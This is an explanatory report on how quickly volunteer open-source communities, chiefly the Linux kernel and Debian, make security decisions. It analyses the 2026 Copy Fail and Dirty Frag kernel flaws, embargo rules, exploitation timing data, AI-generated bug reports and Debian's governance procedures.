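# Can volunteer peer-production communities make safety-critical decisions fast enough?

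## What is being timed, and what counts as fast enough

In peer production, many self-selected contributors make a shared good without a firm's chain of command. The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers), the Debian operating system, the programming language PHP and the encyclopedia Wikipedia are largely made this way, as are many of the tools that AI developers use. The people who run such projects sometimes have to decide quickly, for instance when someone finds a flaw that lets attackers take over a machine. They often decide by discussion, which has a reputation for being slow. How fair that reputation is depends on which part of the response is timed and how long attackers take.

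*Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002) gave the original account of peer production. In the 1930s, Ronald Coase had explained that firms exist because buying and selling on a market has costs, such as those of making and enforcing contracts. Where those costs exceed the cost of running an organisation, people put the work under a manager instead. Free software did not fit this explanation, because most of its programmers worked without an order from a boss or a price for the particular task. Benkler, a legal scholar, argued that individuals know their own talents and free time better than a manager or a price can capture, so a large crowd of people who pick their own tasks can match people to work very well. For this to happen, the work must split into pieces that people can do independently, most of the pieces must be small, and combining them must take little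 effort.

Benkler's last condition applies to emergencies, although he was not writing about them. Thousands of people can share the work of looking for bugs, but somebody has to decide for everyone whether to publish a fix today or withdraw a release. That decision falls under what Benkler called integration, meaning quality control and the combining of contributions into a whole. The mechanisms he listed for integration included a "limited reintroduction of hierarchy", so peer production has always allowed some people to be in charge of some things.

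"Volunteer" is also a matter of degree. Benkler acknowledged that some programmers take part because a boss told them to, and he counted companies such as IBM and Red Hat among the contributors to free software. Employers now pay many of the people who maintain the Linux kernel, and foundations pay for staff and servers in other projects. Pay affects timing because a paid maintainer is more likely to be at a desk when a report arrives, but it usually does not give one employer command of the project. Here, a volunteer community means one in which no single employer can order the contributors as a whole to act.

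### How such communities decide

Consensus means deciding by discussion until no serious objection remains, without a binding vote or a single decider. It has no set end, and its length depends on the most persistent objector. A vote has a set end, but it also has a minimum length because members need notice and time to cast their ballots. Some projects give the final say to one person, often the founder, who can settle a matter in minutes if awake and reachable. Others rely on delegated authority, in which a named person or team, such as a security team, is given power in advance to act without asking the whole community. The community still has to reach agreement, which can be slow, but it does so before the emergency.

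Real projects mix these methods. *Commons-Based Peer Production in the Work of Yochai Benkler*, a later summary of his theory, describes participatory, meritocratic and charismatic models of self-governance. It calls the meritocratic model "do-ocracy", in which authority goes to those who do the work. A project may argue for months over its constitution and still let one trusted maintainer apply a security fix alone. Knowing that a community is "consensus-based" is therefore little help in predicting how it will act in an emergency, unless one also knows which decisions require consensus.

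### The stages of a response

The time that a community takes to deal with a dangerous problem is the sum of five parts:

**total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to build a fix + time to ship + time to install**

The clock starts when anyone, whether an attacker or an honest researcher, first knows of the problem. The noticing stage lasts until someone able to act also knows of it. The decision delay runs from then until that person or group chooses a course of action. Building is writing and testing a fix, shipping is publishing and delivering it, and installing is whatever users must do before it protects them.

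For users, this sum is the exposure window, the time during which a known problem can harm them. It ends when they have installed the fix or have some other protection. A mitigation (a temporary step such as switching off the faulty feature) can end the window before a fix exists. A response is fast enough if the window ends before serious harm occurs.

The formula simplifies in two ways. Stages can overlap, as when one programmer writes the fix while others still debate whether to apply it, which makes the total time less than the sum. Installation time also differs between users, so the same response can be in time for one and too late for another.

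Invented numbers can illustrate the second point. Suppose a project takes 2 days to notice a flaw, 4 to decide what to do, 3 to build a fix and 1 to ship it, and a typical user takes another 40 days to install it. Halving the decision time cuts the total from 50 days to 48, or 4%, which hardly helps the typical user. A careful user who installs the fix within a day is protected by day 9 instead of day 11. If attacks begin on day 10, the faster decision protects the careful user in time, but the typical user is still exposed when they begin. Quick decisions therefore help most where installation takes little or no time, as on a website that the community runs.

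### How a fix reaches users

Much of the delay arises when a fix is handed from one group to another. The project that writes a piece of software is called upstream. A distribution is a project or company, such as Debian, that packages upstream software and delivers updates to users. Many users stay on older versions because those are stable and familiar, so the distribution often cannot simply pass on the newest release and instead needs a backport, which is a fix adapted to an older version still in use. Each handover adds work and can also add a decision. For example, the distribution may still be judging how urgent a fix is after upstream has published it.

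Researchers who find a flaw commonly practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the maintainers privately first, and the public on an agreed date, often up to 90 days later. Until that date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. This period is called the embargo. It relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, and AI tools have made it more likely that someone will.

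An embargo also limits who can take part in the decision, because an open discussion would reveal the flaw. Any project that accepts private reports must therefore let a small group act for the rest, at least until the embargo ends, even if its members strongly prefer consensus in other matters. The group's members may still disagree, but they have far fewer people to persuade.

### Release, repair and rollback

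The harm from a slow decision depends on what happens while people are still discussing it. Without a deadline, the status quo continues until the participants agree to change it, which is safe for some decisions but not others.

Delaying a new release is usually safe. Users keep the version they have and go without the benefits of the new one for a few more weeks. A single stubborn objector does little damage and may do some good, because a long discussion gives people time to find faults. There are exceptions, such as a release that includes a security fix, but then the urgent part of the decision is a repair.

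Delay in repairing a vulnerability leaves users exposed. The risk may be low while the flaw is secret, but it rises steeply once attackers know of it. Rushing can also do harm, since administrators become more likely to put off the next fix if this one breaks working systems, and an incomplete fix can leave the hole open while revealing its location to attackers. Some discussion is therefore warranted, but each objection keeps users exposed for longer, whereas an objection to a release only prolongs a harmless wait.

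A rollback is a return to an earlier version, or the withdrawal of a release. Delaying a rollback lets more copies of the bad release spread. A bad package that a hundred people have downloaded by noon may be on ten thousand machines by evening (again invented figures), and all of them will need cleaning. For an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, the harm from waiting is partly permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. A community could therefore sensibly require broad agreement before a release but allow one person to withdraw it.

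### How soon attackers strike

For software flaws, the time until serious harm can be roughly measured from the day a flaw becomes public to the first evidence that attackers are using it. Exploiting such flaws is now the most common way for attackers to break in. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of the breaches in its 2025 data began this way, more than began with stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

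Google's threat researchers found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, gives an estimate of minus 7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can greatly lower such an average, so it does not describe the typical flaw. Still, when attacks begin before a patch is available, a faster decision cannot prevent the first attack and can only reduce the number of later victims.

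The security company VulnCheck instead counts from the day a flaw is published in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. For about 29% of them, that evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws, while the median time from publication to known exploitation shortened from 120 days to 80 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

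Other companies give much shorter times. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported that the security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked fell within the first week. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) draws on attack reports from 500,000 servers. Of 332 exploited flaws, attackers tried 36% within a day of publication and another 27% by the end of the first week. The time can be even shorter once working attack code is public. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reported that 91% of the exploited flaws with public attack code came under attack within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes.

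The median of 80 days and the average of three differ because the companies count different sets of flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw that first showed signs of exploitation in the period, even if it had been public for a long time. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, 34 of which attackers could exploit without a password or any action by a user. Rapid7's group is closer to the emergencies that test a community's decision-making. All of these percentages also leave out the flaws that attackers never use. Garrity put the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 at only 1.4% of the number published. Most flaws can therefore wait, and part of the delay in making decisions comes from working out which ones are urgent.

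AI is the main reason to expect these times to shrink further. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs originally built for authorised security testing in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It said attacks had become cheaper largely because these programs were widely available and could be combined with cheap, capable open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster and searched more exhaustively than human attackers, but the weaknesses they used were not new, and the NCSC thought good practice could have prevented nearly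 everything it had seen.

That is stronger evidence of faster attacks on familiar weaknesses than of attackers exploiting a flood of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In Rapid7's third-quarter data, AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports. However, most of the exploitation figures above come from before the autumn, so they may well understate the present speed.

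Installing a patch takes weeks or months. The news site CyberScoop reported that in Verizon's 2025 data, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports longer medians from the credit-rating company Moody's, 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 for the rest, using data up to February 2026. These figures make the 40 days in the invented example look realistic, and they are far longer than attackers need to exploit the worst flaws.

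A directive that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced in June 2026 gives one official measure of "fast enough". It sets federal agencies' deadlines for fixing software flaws according to risk. CyberScoop reported that the shortest deadline is three days, for a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria: it affects a publicly exposed system, can be exploited automatically, gives attackers total control, and is already known to be exploited. The deadline applies to the agencies that install software, not to the projects that write it. But if a community takes a week to agree on a fix for such a flaw, agencies have nothing to install for more than twice those three days.

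## How the Linux kernel handled the Copy Fail flaw

In spring 2026, Linux kernel developers fixed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a serious security flaw, within nine days of learning about it. When a security company published working attack code four weeks later, the largest distributions still had no fix for their users. Disagreement seems to have caused hardly any of the delay.

### Who decides

A few maintainers, some members of the security team and Linus Torvalds can settle most kernel emergencies among themselves, because a security fix doesn't need a vote or a general discussion. Each kernel subsystem, such as networking or cryptography, has maintainers who accept or reject changes to it. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, as it stood that spring, anyone who found a flaw was supposed to report it privately to the maintainers of the affected code and send a copy to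 the security team. Members of this team, who share a private mailing list, check reports, bring in the right maintainers and help with the fix. The finished fix goes to Torvalds, who founded the project and still controls the main tree, the official copy of the source code.

Few people run the main tree directly. Most use a kernel from a stable series, which starts from one of Torvalds's releases and then receives only fixes. The project maintains some of these series for years, and many distributions build on them. Greg Kroah-Hartman manages the stable releases. The biography for his talk *LLMs and the kernel security process* also lists him as a member of the security team and of the separate team that assigns CVE numbers to kernel flaws, a task the project took over in 2024. He has been on the security team since it was created in 2005, according to his *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*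 (2023).

Kroah-Hartman is one of the paid maintainers, employed as a Fellow by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the 2026 changes to the reporting rules, is a lead developer at the software company HAProxy, according to the programmer Willison (2026). It is unclear how much of the time such people spend on security reports is part of their jobs. The security team is informal and cannot sign a non-disclosure agreement because it is not a legal entity.

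### How long a fix may stay secret

Under the kernel's written rule, the time limit for releasing a fix runs from when a sound fix exists. If the flaw is already public, the developers release the fix immediately. If it is still secret, they prefer to release the fix as soon as it is ready, but the reporter or an affected party may ask for a delay of up to 7 calendar days. In exceptional cases the delay can be extended to 14 days, if those involved agree that the flaw is critical enough to need the time. The only valid reason for a delay is to allow for testing and for large rollouts that require coordination.

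Under this rule, nobody can hold back a finished fix beyond the second week. That limits the delay from disagreement, but not the time spent writing the fix.

Distributions have a private mailing list, linux-distros, where their security staff can prepare updates before a flaw becomes public. The embargo starts with the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists, and should last no more than 14 days. If a reporter writes to the kernel developers and linux-distros on the same day, the 14 days may run out before the developers have a fix. The kernel documentation therefore strongly recommends that reporters not contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. As a result, the distributions learn of a flaw late, and only if the reporter then writes to linux-distros as well.

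Openwall, which hosts the list, has published figures on 44 reports from January to July 2025. The median embargo was 7.0 days and the mean 7.2, with a range from 15 hours to 20.2 days. Only four reports concerned the kernel itself. Their embargoes lasted 8.9, 14.6, 14.9 and 20.2 days, an average of 14.6 days, compared with 6.4 for the other 40. In the longest case, the list was asked to wait until the patch was in a stable release due on 2 April. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but their longer embargoes are what one would expect if the two timetables are poorly matched.

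The figures are also weak evidence of how fast the software's developers made decisions, because they count only the days between the message to linux-distros and the public announcement. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, published the fix for one flaw 47 days before telling the list about it.

### From the report to the first attacks

Copy Fail came from an optimisation that developers added to the kernel's cryptographic code in 2017. It allowed an ordinary user to alter the copies of trusted programs in memory and so take full control of the machine. An attacker first had to be able to run a program on the machine, so the danger was greatest on shared servers and systems that run other people's code. Almost every mainstream distribution was vulnerable, according to *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from CERT-EU, the computer emergency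 team of the EU institutions.

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori reported the flaw to the kernel developers. The table below combines the dates in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) with later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately | – | 0 |
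| 1 April | The fix enters the main tree | 9 | 9 |
| 22 April | The kernel's CVE team publishes an entry | 21 | 30 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit | 7 | 37 |
| 30 April | The fix reaches older stable kernels | 1 | 38 |
| 1 May | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 1 | 39 |

The CVE entry was published at 08:15 UTC on 22 April, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database. An early copy of the entry at GCVE (2026), another such database, has the same time and no severity score. Some accounts date the entry to 25 April because Sasha Levin, a member of the CVE team, added a score to the existing entry that day, according to the kernel project's log.

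The first nine days include both the decision and the writing of the fix, and the dates do not show how long each took. The decision probably took less than nine days, because a message on a public kernel mailing list already mentioned "page-cache exposure" on 27 March. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, later pointed out this message in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026), a post on oss-security, the public mailing list for discussing flaws in open-source software.

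After 1 April, the response nearly stopped for anyone on an older kernel. On the day the exploit appeared, James (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, warned that only versions 7.0, 6.19.12 and 6.18.22 contained the fix and that everything before 6.18 was still vulnerable. The next day at 12:30 UTC, Massimiliano Pellizzer of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, posted a patch that he had taken from the older 6.12 stable series (Pellizzer, 2026, in *crypto*). The patch was the third in a set of eight, so the backport took some work. But older kernels had gone without the fix for four weeks, and the kernel developers evidently backported it in about a day once the exploit was public, so technical difficulty can explain only a small part of the delay.

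Attackers moved about as quickly as the figures in the previous section suggest. UCLA's notice of 30 April already mentioned reports of attacks, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-31431*. CERT-EU reported in its 30 April advisory that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Debian released its update later that day.

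In the meantime, CERT-EU told administrators to mitigate the flaw by switching off the faulty component, which most systems could do without. James passed on a warning from another researcher, Brad Spengler, that the published commands would not work on some common enterprise kernels because their makers had built the component in permanently. Administrators who followed the instructions on those systems may have wrongly thought they were safe.

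### Why the distributions were caught out

Theori had told the people who could fix the kernel, and nobody was obliged to tell anyone else. The security team considers its work finished once a fix is in Torvalds's tree. The CVE team does not follow the public mailing lists. Theori could have written to linux-distros after 1 April but was not required to. Its chief executive, Brian Pak, said the company had given the kernel security team a fully working exploit and learned only later that such details do not automatically reach the distributions.

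The distributions did receive the CVE entry. Red Hat's *Bug 2460538 (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) shows that the company's bug tracker imported it at 09:01 UTC on 22 April, 46 minutes after publication. But the entry only repeated the programmers' description of the fix, which was about removing complexity from a cryptographic function, and contained no hint that the flaw let any user take over the machine.

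The score that Levin added three days later helped little. Copy Fail received 7.8 out of 10. Alexander Peslyak, the founder of Openwall, who writes as Solar Designer, counted 168 kernel flaws scored that same Saturday, with values from 7.1 to 9.8, so a distribution that sorted its work by score would have had no reason to start with Copy Fail. The explanation attached to the score described corrupted cryptographic data and system crashes, although the company had supplied an exploit that gave full control. James asked how anyone could call that accurate.

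Most of the distributions' delay was in noticing the flaw. They had an entry in their systems for a week but did not know what it meant. The kernel developers, however, had known about the flaw since March, so the wait for a backport to the older stable series was a decision delay by the definition used here, even though there is no sign that anybody argued against backporting. It seems that nobody was responsible for the task until the exploit made it urgent.

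### The argument over who should give warnings

Kroah-Hartman did not accept that the process had failed. Replying to Peslyak in *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), he repeated what he described as decades-old advice that users must update to the latest release, because only that contains every known fix. He also rejected the idea that his colleagues should have seen the danger coming. He wrote in the *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* thread (2026) that reports of flaws that let a local user gain extra privileges arrive all the time. In his view, this one stood out only afterwards, because Theori chose to publish its exploit to show off its tool. Asked whether the team had received the exploit with the report, Kroah-Hartman (2026) said he did not remember, because hundreds if not thousands of reports had come in since then.

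Peslyak did not expect the CVE team to get every score right, but he asked it to message linux-distros directly about the few flaws likely to become prominent, ideally a week before full publication. Kroah-Hartman said the team was not allowed to do this. He said that if it warned anyone in advance, it would have to tell everyone about everything, and that this was the only policy "all the legal/governmental agencies" had agreed to.

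James thought the team could have helped without any private warning, for instance by including full links and context in the public record of each fix. Emily Shepherd, another participant, objected that the rules leave nearly all the coordination to the reporter. The reporter must work out whom to contact, decide whether to tell the distributions, and request a CVE number. Shepherd (2026) argued that the project's own security team is nearly always better placed to do this, and suggested that all reports should go to one address. She called the process opaque and seemingly hostile. Kroah-Hartman replied by asking whether she meant hostile to "distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases".

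That reply does not fit Copy Fail very well. Updating would have helped users of Amazon Linux, which Theori had tested with version 6.18.8, because version 6.18.22 contained the fix. But Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16 build on the 6.12 series, and the kernel project had no fixed 6.12 release until 30 April. Until then, these distributions would have had to move to a newer series, which many of their customers pay them to avoid. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of kernel CVE data, found more generally that newer kernels get patches sooner while older ones keep unresolved flaws.

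Kroah-Hartman's argument about advance notice is stronger. The security team could not have known when Theori would publish, and a private list that includes only some distributions is hard to justify to those left out. His policy does not rule out James's suggestion, however, because by 22 April the fix had been public for three weeks and a clearer CVE entry would have reached everyone at once. The main drawback of a clearer entry is that attackers can read it too. If the 22 April entry had explained the danger, attackers and distributions would have started racing each other a week earlier, while the older kernels were still unfixed. A clearer entry would therefore have been safe only if somebody had prepared the backports first.

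### AI and the case against embargoes

AI tools have since made it harder for kernel developers to keep fixing flaws quietly and quickly. Tarreau, whom Willison quoted in April, said that the security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week as worthless AI-written reports were added. By early 2026 it was receiving between five and ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team also began to see two people report the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before and was now happening every day.

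Kroah-Hartman (2026) added in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicate reports now arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. If several honest researchers can find a flaw in the same week with similar tools, attackers can presumably find it too. An embargo then hides the flaw from administrators who could protect their systems and programmers who could help fix it, while attackers may already know about it.

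Whether a flaw stays secret until its embargo ends depends heavily on how quickly outsiders rediscover it. Real flaws differ in how easy they are to find, so the daily rates here are invented for illustration. If the chance that any outsider finds the flaw is 1% each day, a 7-day embargo has a 93% chance of ending before anyone does, and a 90-day embargo has a 40% chance. If the daily chance is 10%, those figures fall to 48% and less than 0.01%. The kernel's limit of one or two weeks therefore suits the new conditions better than the 90 days common elsewhere, although even a week is risky.

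The embargo on Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws with an effect similar to Copy Fail's, lasted less than a day. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported his discovery privately on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Nine hours after he reported one of the two flaws, another researcher independently reported the same one. On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros. According to his timeline, quoted in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, the embargo was to last five days, but he would publish at once if somebody else published first. An unrelated third party published an exploit that same day. Kim then released his own account at the kernel maintainers' request.

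The distributions were unprepared again. On 8 May, one of the two flaws still had no kernel patch, and users of Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and several other systems had no fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) described the subsequent rush to release patches.

Supporters of embargoes can point out that five more days would have let the distributions prepare their updates, and that publishing everything on 30 April would have exposed users a week earlier. Opponents can answer that at least two researchers knew of one flaw on the first day, so the secrecy may have protected nobody, and that more programmers working on the second patch might have finished it sooner. Which side is right depends on whether attackers had the flaw before 7 May, which cannot be determined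 from these accounts.

The kernel developers moved towards the opponents' position. Tarreau's *Documentation* (2026), a set of changes he sent out on 9 May, requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public. His reason was that several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should write to the public list but hold back the code that triggers the bug, and give it to maintainers privately if they ask. Tarreau also argued that closed discussions tend to produce worse fixes, because fewer people test the fixes and the participants may overlook legitimate uses of the code.

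Other changes in the set were meant to save the security team's time. Reporters who know the process no longer need to copy the team in when they write to a large group of maintainers. A new document defines which problems count as security bugs, because most reports the team received were about ordinary bugs. The private list is now for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. A week later, Torvalds complained in a release announcement that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" (TechSpot, 2026).

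It is unclear how these rules would have applied to Copy Fail, which was urgent and easy to exploit but which Theori had also used to advertise an AI tool. If Theori had treated the flaw as public, the distributions could have read the report in March. They might still have missed it, since the message of 27 March was on a public list and apparently alerted none of them. Nobody needs permission to pass on a public warning, but a busy distribution still has to spot it among thousands of other messages.

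*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists other software maintainers who have drawn similar conclusions, including the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that help computers look up internet addresses. The kernel project has also kept revising its own rules. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 7.4 brings an updated guide to first reports, follow-ups and fixes for bugs found with AI. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) says that AI-found bugs now go through the public process without an embargo, because secrecy only delays the fix when so many people are finding the same bugs.

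Private reporting continues for other flaws, but an error can make them public. In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to the public kernel mailing list by mistake. Two had a severity score of 9.0, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

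### Finding the urgent flaws among thousands

Figures from the second half of 2026 mostly measure the number of kernel flaws, not how quickly developers respond. The kernel developers used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per version. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and was close to 2,000 by September, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). In July the project published 432 CVE entries in about 31 hours. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Schaumann (2026) concluded that ranking individual kernel changes was no longer feasible. Kroah-Hartman (2026) answered that companies would have to rethink how they update all their systems, not only the kernel.

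Two days after Schaumann's message, Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the distribution company CIQ, showed in the same thread that ranking might still be possible (Alsawaf, 2026). Alsawaf had used Anthropic's Claude models to assess all 481 kernel flaws published since the start of the month. A cheap model dropped 214 based on their descriptions, then read the code changes for the remaining 267 and dropped another 204. A stronger model studied the last 63 in depth, dropped 36, and tried to refute its own findings on the other 27. None of the 481 turned out to need an emergency update on ordinary systems, although nine could be urgent for particular setups.

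The exercise cost about $192, or 40 cents per flaw. Alsawaf warned that a single pass was unreliable, and later checks overturned two findings that earlier ones had rated as serious. Nobody has checked all the dismissals by hand, so the number of dangerous flaws the models missed is unknown. Alsawaf had chosen Copy Fail as his example of why severity scores are a poor guide. Its score and description gave the distributions almost no indication of the danger, but a system that reads the code changes would have had a chance of recognising it on 22 April, a week before the exploit.

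## How Debian makes urgent and ordinary decisions

Debian was one of the distributions without a fix when the Copy Fail exploit appeared, but it released a corrected kernel the next day. One volunteer did most of the work and did not need the rest of the project's permission. When Debian's roughly one thousand developers decide something together, it normally takes at least four weeks.

### From a report to an advisory

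Debian's security team looks after the stable release, the version meant for everyday use, for three years. A separate long-term support project then provides updates for another two. Samuel Henrique, a Debian volunteer who works on security at Amazon, explained the team's procedure in a talk covered in *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025).

Twice a day, a program copies newly published CVE entries into the team's tracker, a shared set of text files that contributors edit. For each entry, somebody has to find out whether Debian includes the software, which versions are affected, and how serious the flaw is. In its guide to the tracker, Debian tells contributors not to trust the CVE description, which may name the wrong versions, and to read the source code if they can.

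Anyone can learn to do this sorting, and contributors can record a judgement without getting agreement first. The others receive an automatic message about each change and may then correct it. Changes to the software behind the tracker's website do need approval first. This division is sensible because a wrong entry in a text file is easy to correct.

The guide's severity levels help the team decide what to fix first. A flaw that lets a local user gain extra privileges normally counts as medium. It can rise to high if the faulty code is very widely used or an exploit is circulating. Under these rules, a contributor could reasonably have rated Copy Fail medium until 29 April and high from then on.

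The team then chooses how to deliver the fix. For a severe flaw, it issues a Debian Security Advisory and publishes the fix at once in a repository reserved for security updates. The fix for a less severe flaw can wait up to two months for the next point release, a periodic collection of corrections to the stable version. The team can also postpone a fix until the package needs another update, or leave the flaw unfixed because fixing it would be riskier.

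Backporting sometimes requires a further judgement. Henrique gave the example of an upstream project that deals with a flaw by removing support for a network protocol. Debian cannot easily do the same in a stable release because some users depend on that protocol. A few people on the team therefore weigh the loss of the feature against the danger of the flaw on behalf of everyone who runs the software.

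Sorting the reported flaws removes most of the work. Of the 40,274 CVE entries published in 2024, Debian fixed 2,046 (about 5%) in its stable release, and it issued 255 advisories. CISA listed only 56 of the flaws relevant to Debian as known to be exploited.

Debian is slower at first to handle flaws that researchers report privately. In its vulnerability disclosure policy, it promises a reply within "several days at most", so the reply alone could take longer than the three days that CISA allows federal agencies for the most dangerous flaws. The team also asks the reporter's permission before it involves anyone else. It encourages reporters to disclose flaws publicly even before a fix exists, unless this would clearly endanger users, because private coordination causes friction and makes it hard to bring in the right experts. Tarreau later made a similar argument for the kernel, but Debian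 adopted its policy before AI tools began to find bugs in large numbers.

### Votes by the whole project

Under Debian's constitution, questions that the security team cannot settle, such as what counts as free software, go to a general resolution, a vote in which all developers can take part. Any developer can propose one with the support of five others. Discussion then lasts two to three weeks, depending on whether people add or change options, and voting takes another two. The project leader, whom the developers elect every year, can shorten or lengthen either stage by up to a week. A resolution therefore normally takes four to five weeks from the formal proposal, and at least two if the leader shortens both stages as much as possible.

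The upper limit on discussion dates from a 2022 reform, which still allows long debate. Before then, each accepted amendment restarted the minimum discussion period, so a contested proposal had no fixed end.

The constitution also lets the leader make any decision that requires urgent action. This excludes decisions that became urgent only because nobody dealt with them earlier, unless there is a fixed deadline. Developers who object to a decision by the leader or a delegate can propose a resolution to overturn it. With ten sponsors, they can put the decision on hold immediately, so one objector alone cannot block it.

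The deadlines ensure a vote only if the proposer still wants one. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed that an AI model released without its original training data should not count as free software, even under a free licence. Debian would have had to keep such models out of its main archive. Zhou had given months of warning, but many developers still felt unprepared to choose, and he withdrew the proposal in May without a vote.

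The delay probably did little harm, however. No attacker stood to gain from it, and the team that admits new packages to the archive could keep judging them one at a time. If Debian had needed to decide whether to withdraw a model that was already causing damage, even the two-week minimum would have been far too long, and the project would have had to rely on the leader's emergency power or on the people who control the archive.

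### How long Debian's repairs take

In a 2001 message to a Debian mailing list, *A look at the time Debian takes to fix a security vulnerability*, Javi compared a year of Debian's advisories with reports on Bugtraq, then a leading public list for security flaws. Debian took an average of 35 days to fix a flaw, but it fixed more than half within 10 days and more than 15% on the same day.

The average is much longer than the median because a few very slow repairs raise it without affecting the median. If exactly half of the flaws took no more than 10 days, the other half must have averaged at least 60 days for the average to reach 35. Javi counted only flaws that Debian had already fixed, so any still open would have pushed the average higher.

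*Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers a much larger sample, with 21,752 vulnerabilities in Debian and 17,434 in Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors. All had CVE numbers issued between 2007 and 2019. The researchers matched each number to the distributions' vulnerability reports, bug reports and advisories, and used the dates to divide the response into three stages. Awareness runs from the vulnerability report to the creation of a bug report for the affected package. Integration lasts until a fix is ready for testing, and testing lasts until users can get the fix.

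The median time from the vulnerability report to the release of a fix was 20 days in Debian and 27 in Fedora. Integration took a median of about a week. Fedora's longest stage was testing, which took a median of 15 days. Debian, which no company controls, was somewhat faster than Fedora, which has a corporate sponsor, but the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to community control.

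Users usually learned of a flaw only when Debian or Fedora was ready to fix it. The median time before an advisory appeared was 17 days, and the median time from advisory to fix was about five hours. Measuring only from the advisory would have missed nearly all of the delay.

Lin and colleagues also examined 345 vulnerabilities that both distributions had fixed, and found that upstream projects had written most of the fixes. Maintainers did not tend to integrate a fix faster when another distribution already had one they could copy before they began their analysis. This suggests that much of the week was spent waiting for somebody's attention or adapting the fix, and relatively little working out how to repair the flaw.

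These figures have several weaknesses as a measure of how quickly Debian decides. The researchers had no date for when a maintainer chose what to do, so the integration stage combines deciding, programming and waiting. They describe their times as an upper bound on the effort involved. They also start timing when the distribution records the flaw, which may be long after an attacker found it, and stop before users install the fix.

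The medians also describe ordinary repairs better than emergencies. Vulnerabilities common to both distributions had a median severity of 5.0 out of 10, and a team that prioritizes well will deliberately postpone many of them. Debian's kernel flaws may be largely missing from the stage times, because the study uses bug reports to date the stages and, under Debian's guide, contributors should not file them for kernel security problems, which a separate group handles.

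Henrique's figures for 2024 are more recent, but they measure the amount of work, not its speed. He did say that Debian had fixed flaws promptly even in its testing and unstable branches, for which it doesn't officially promise security support. New software enters unstable first, then moves to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release.
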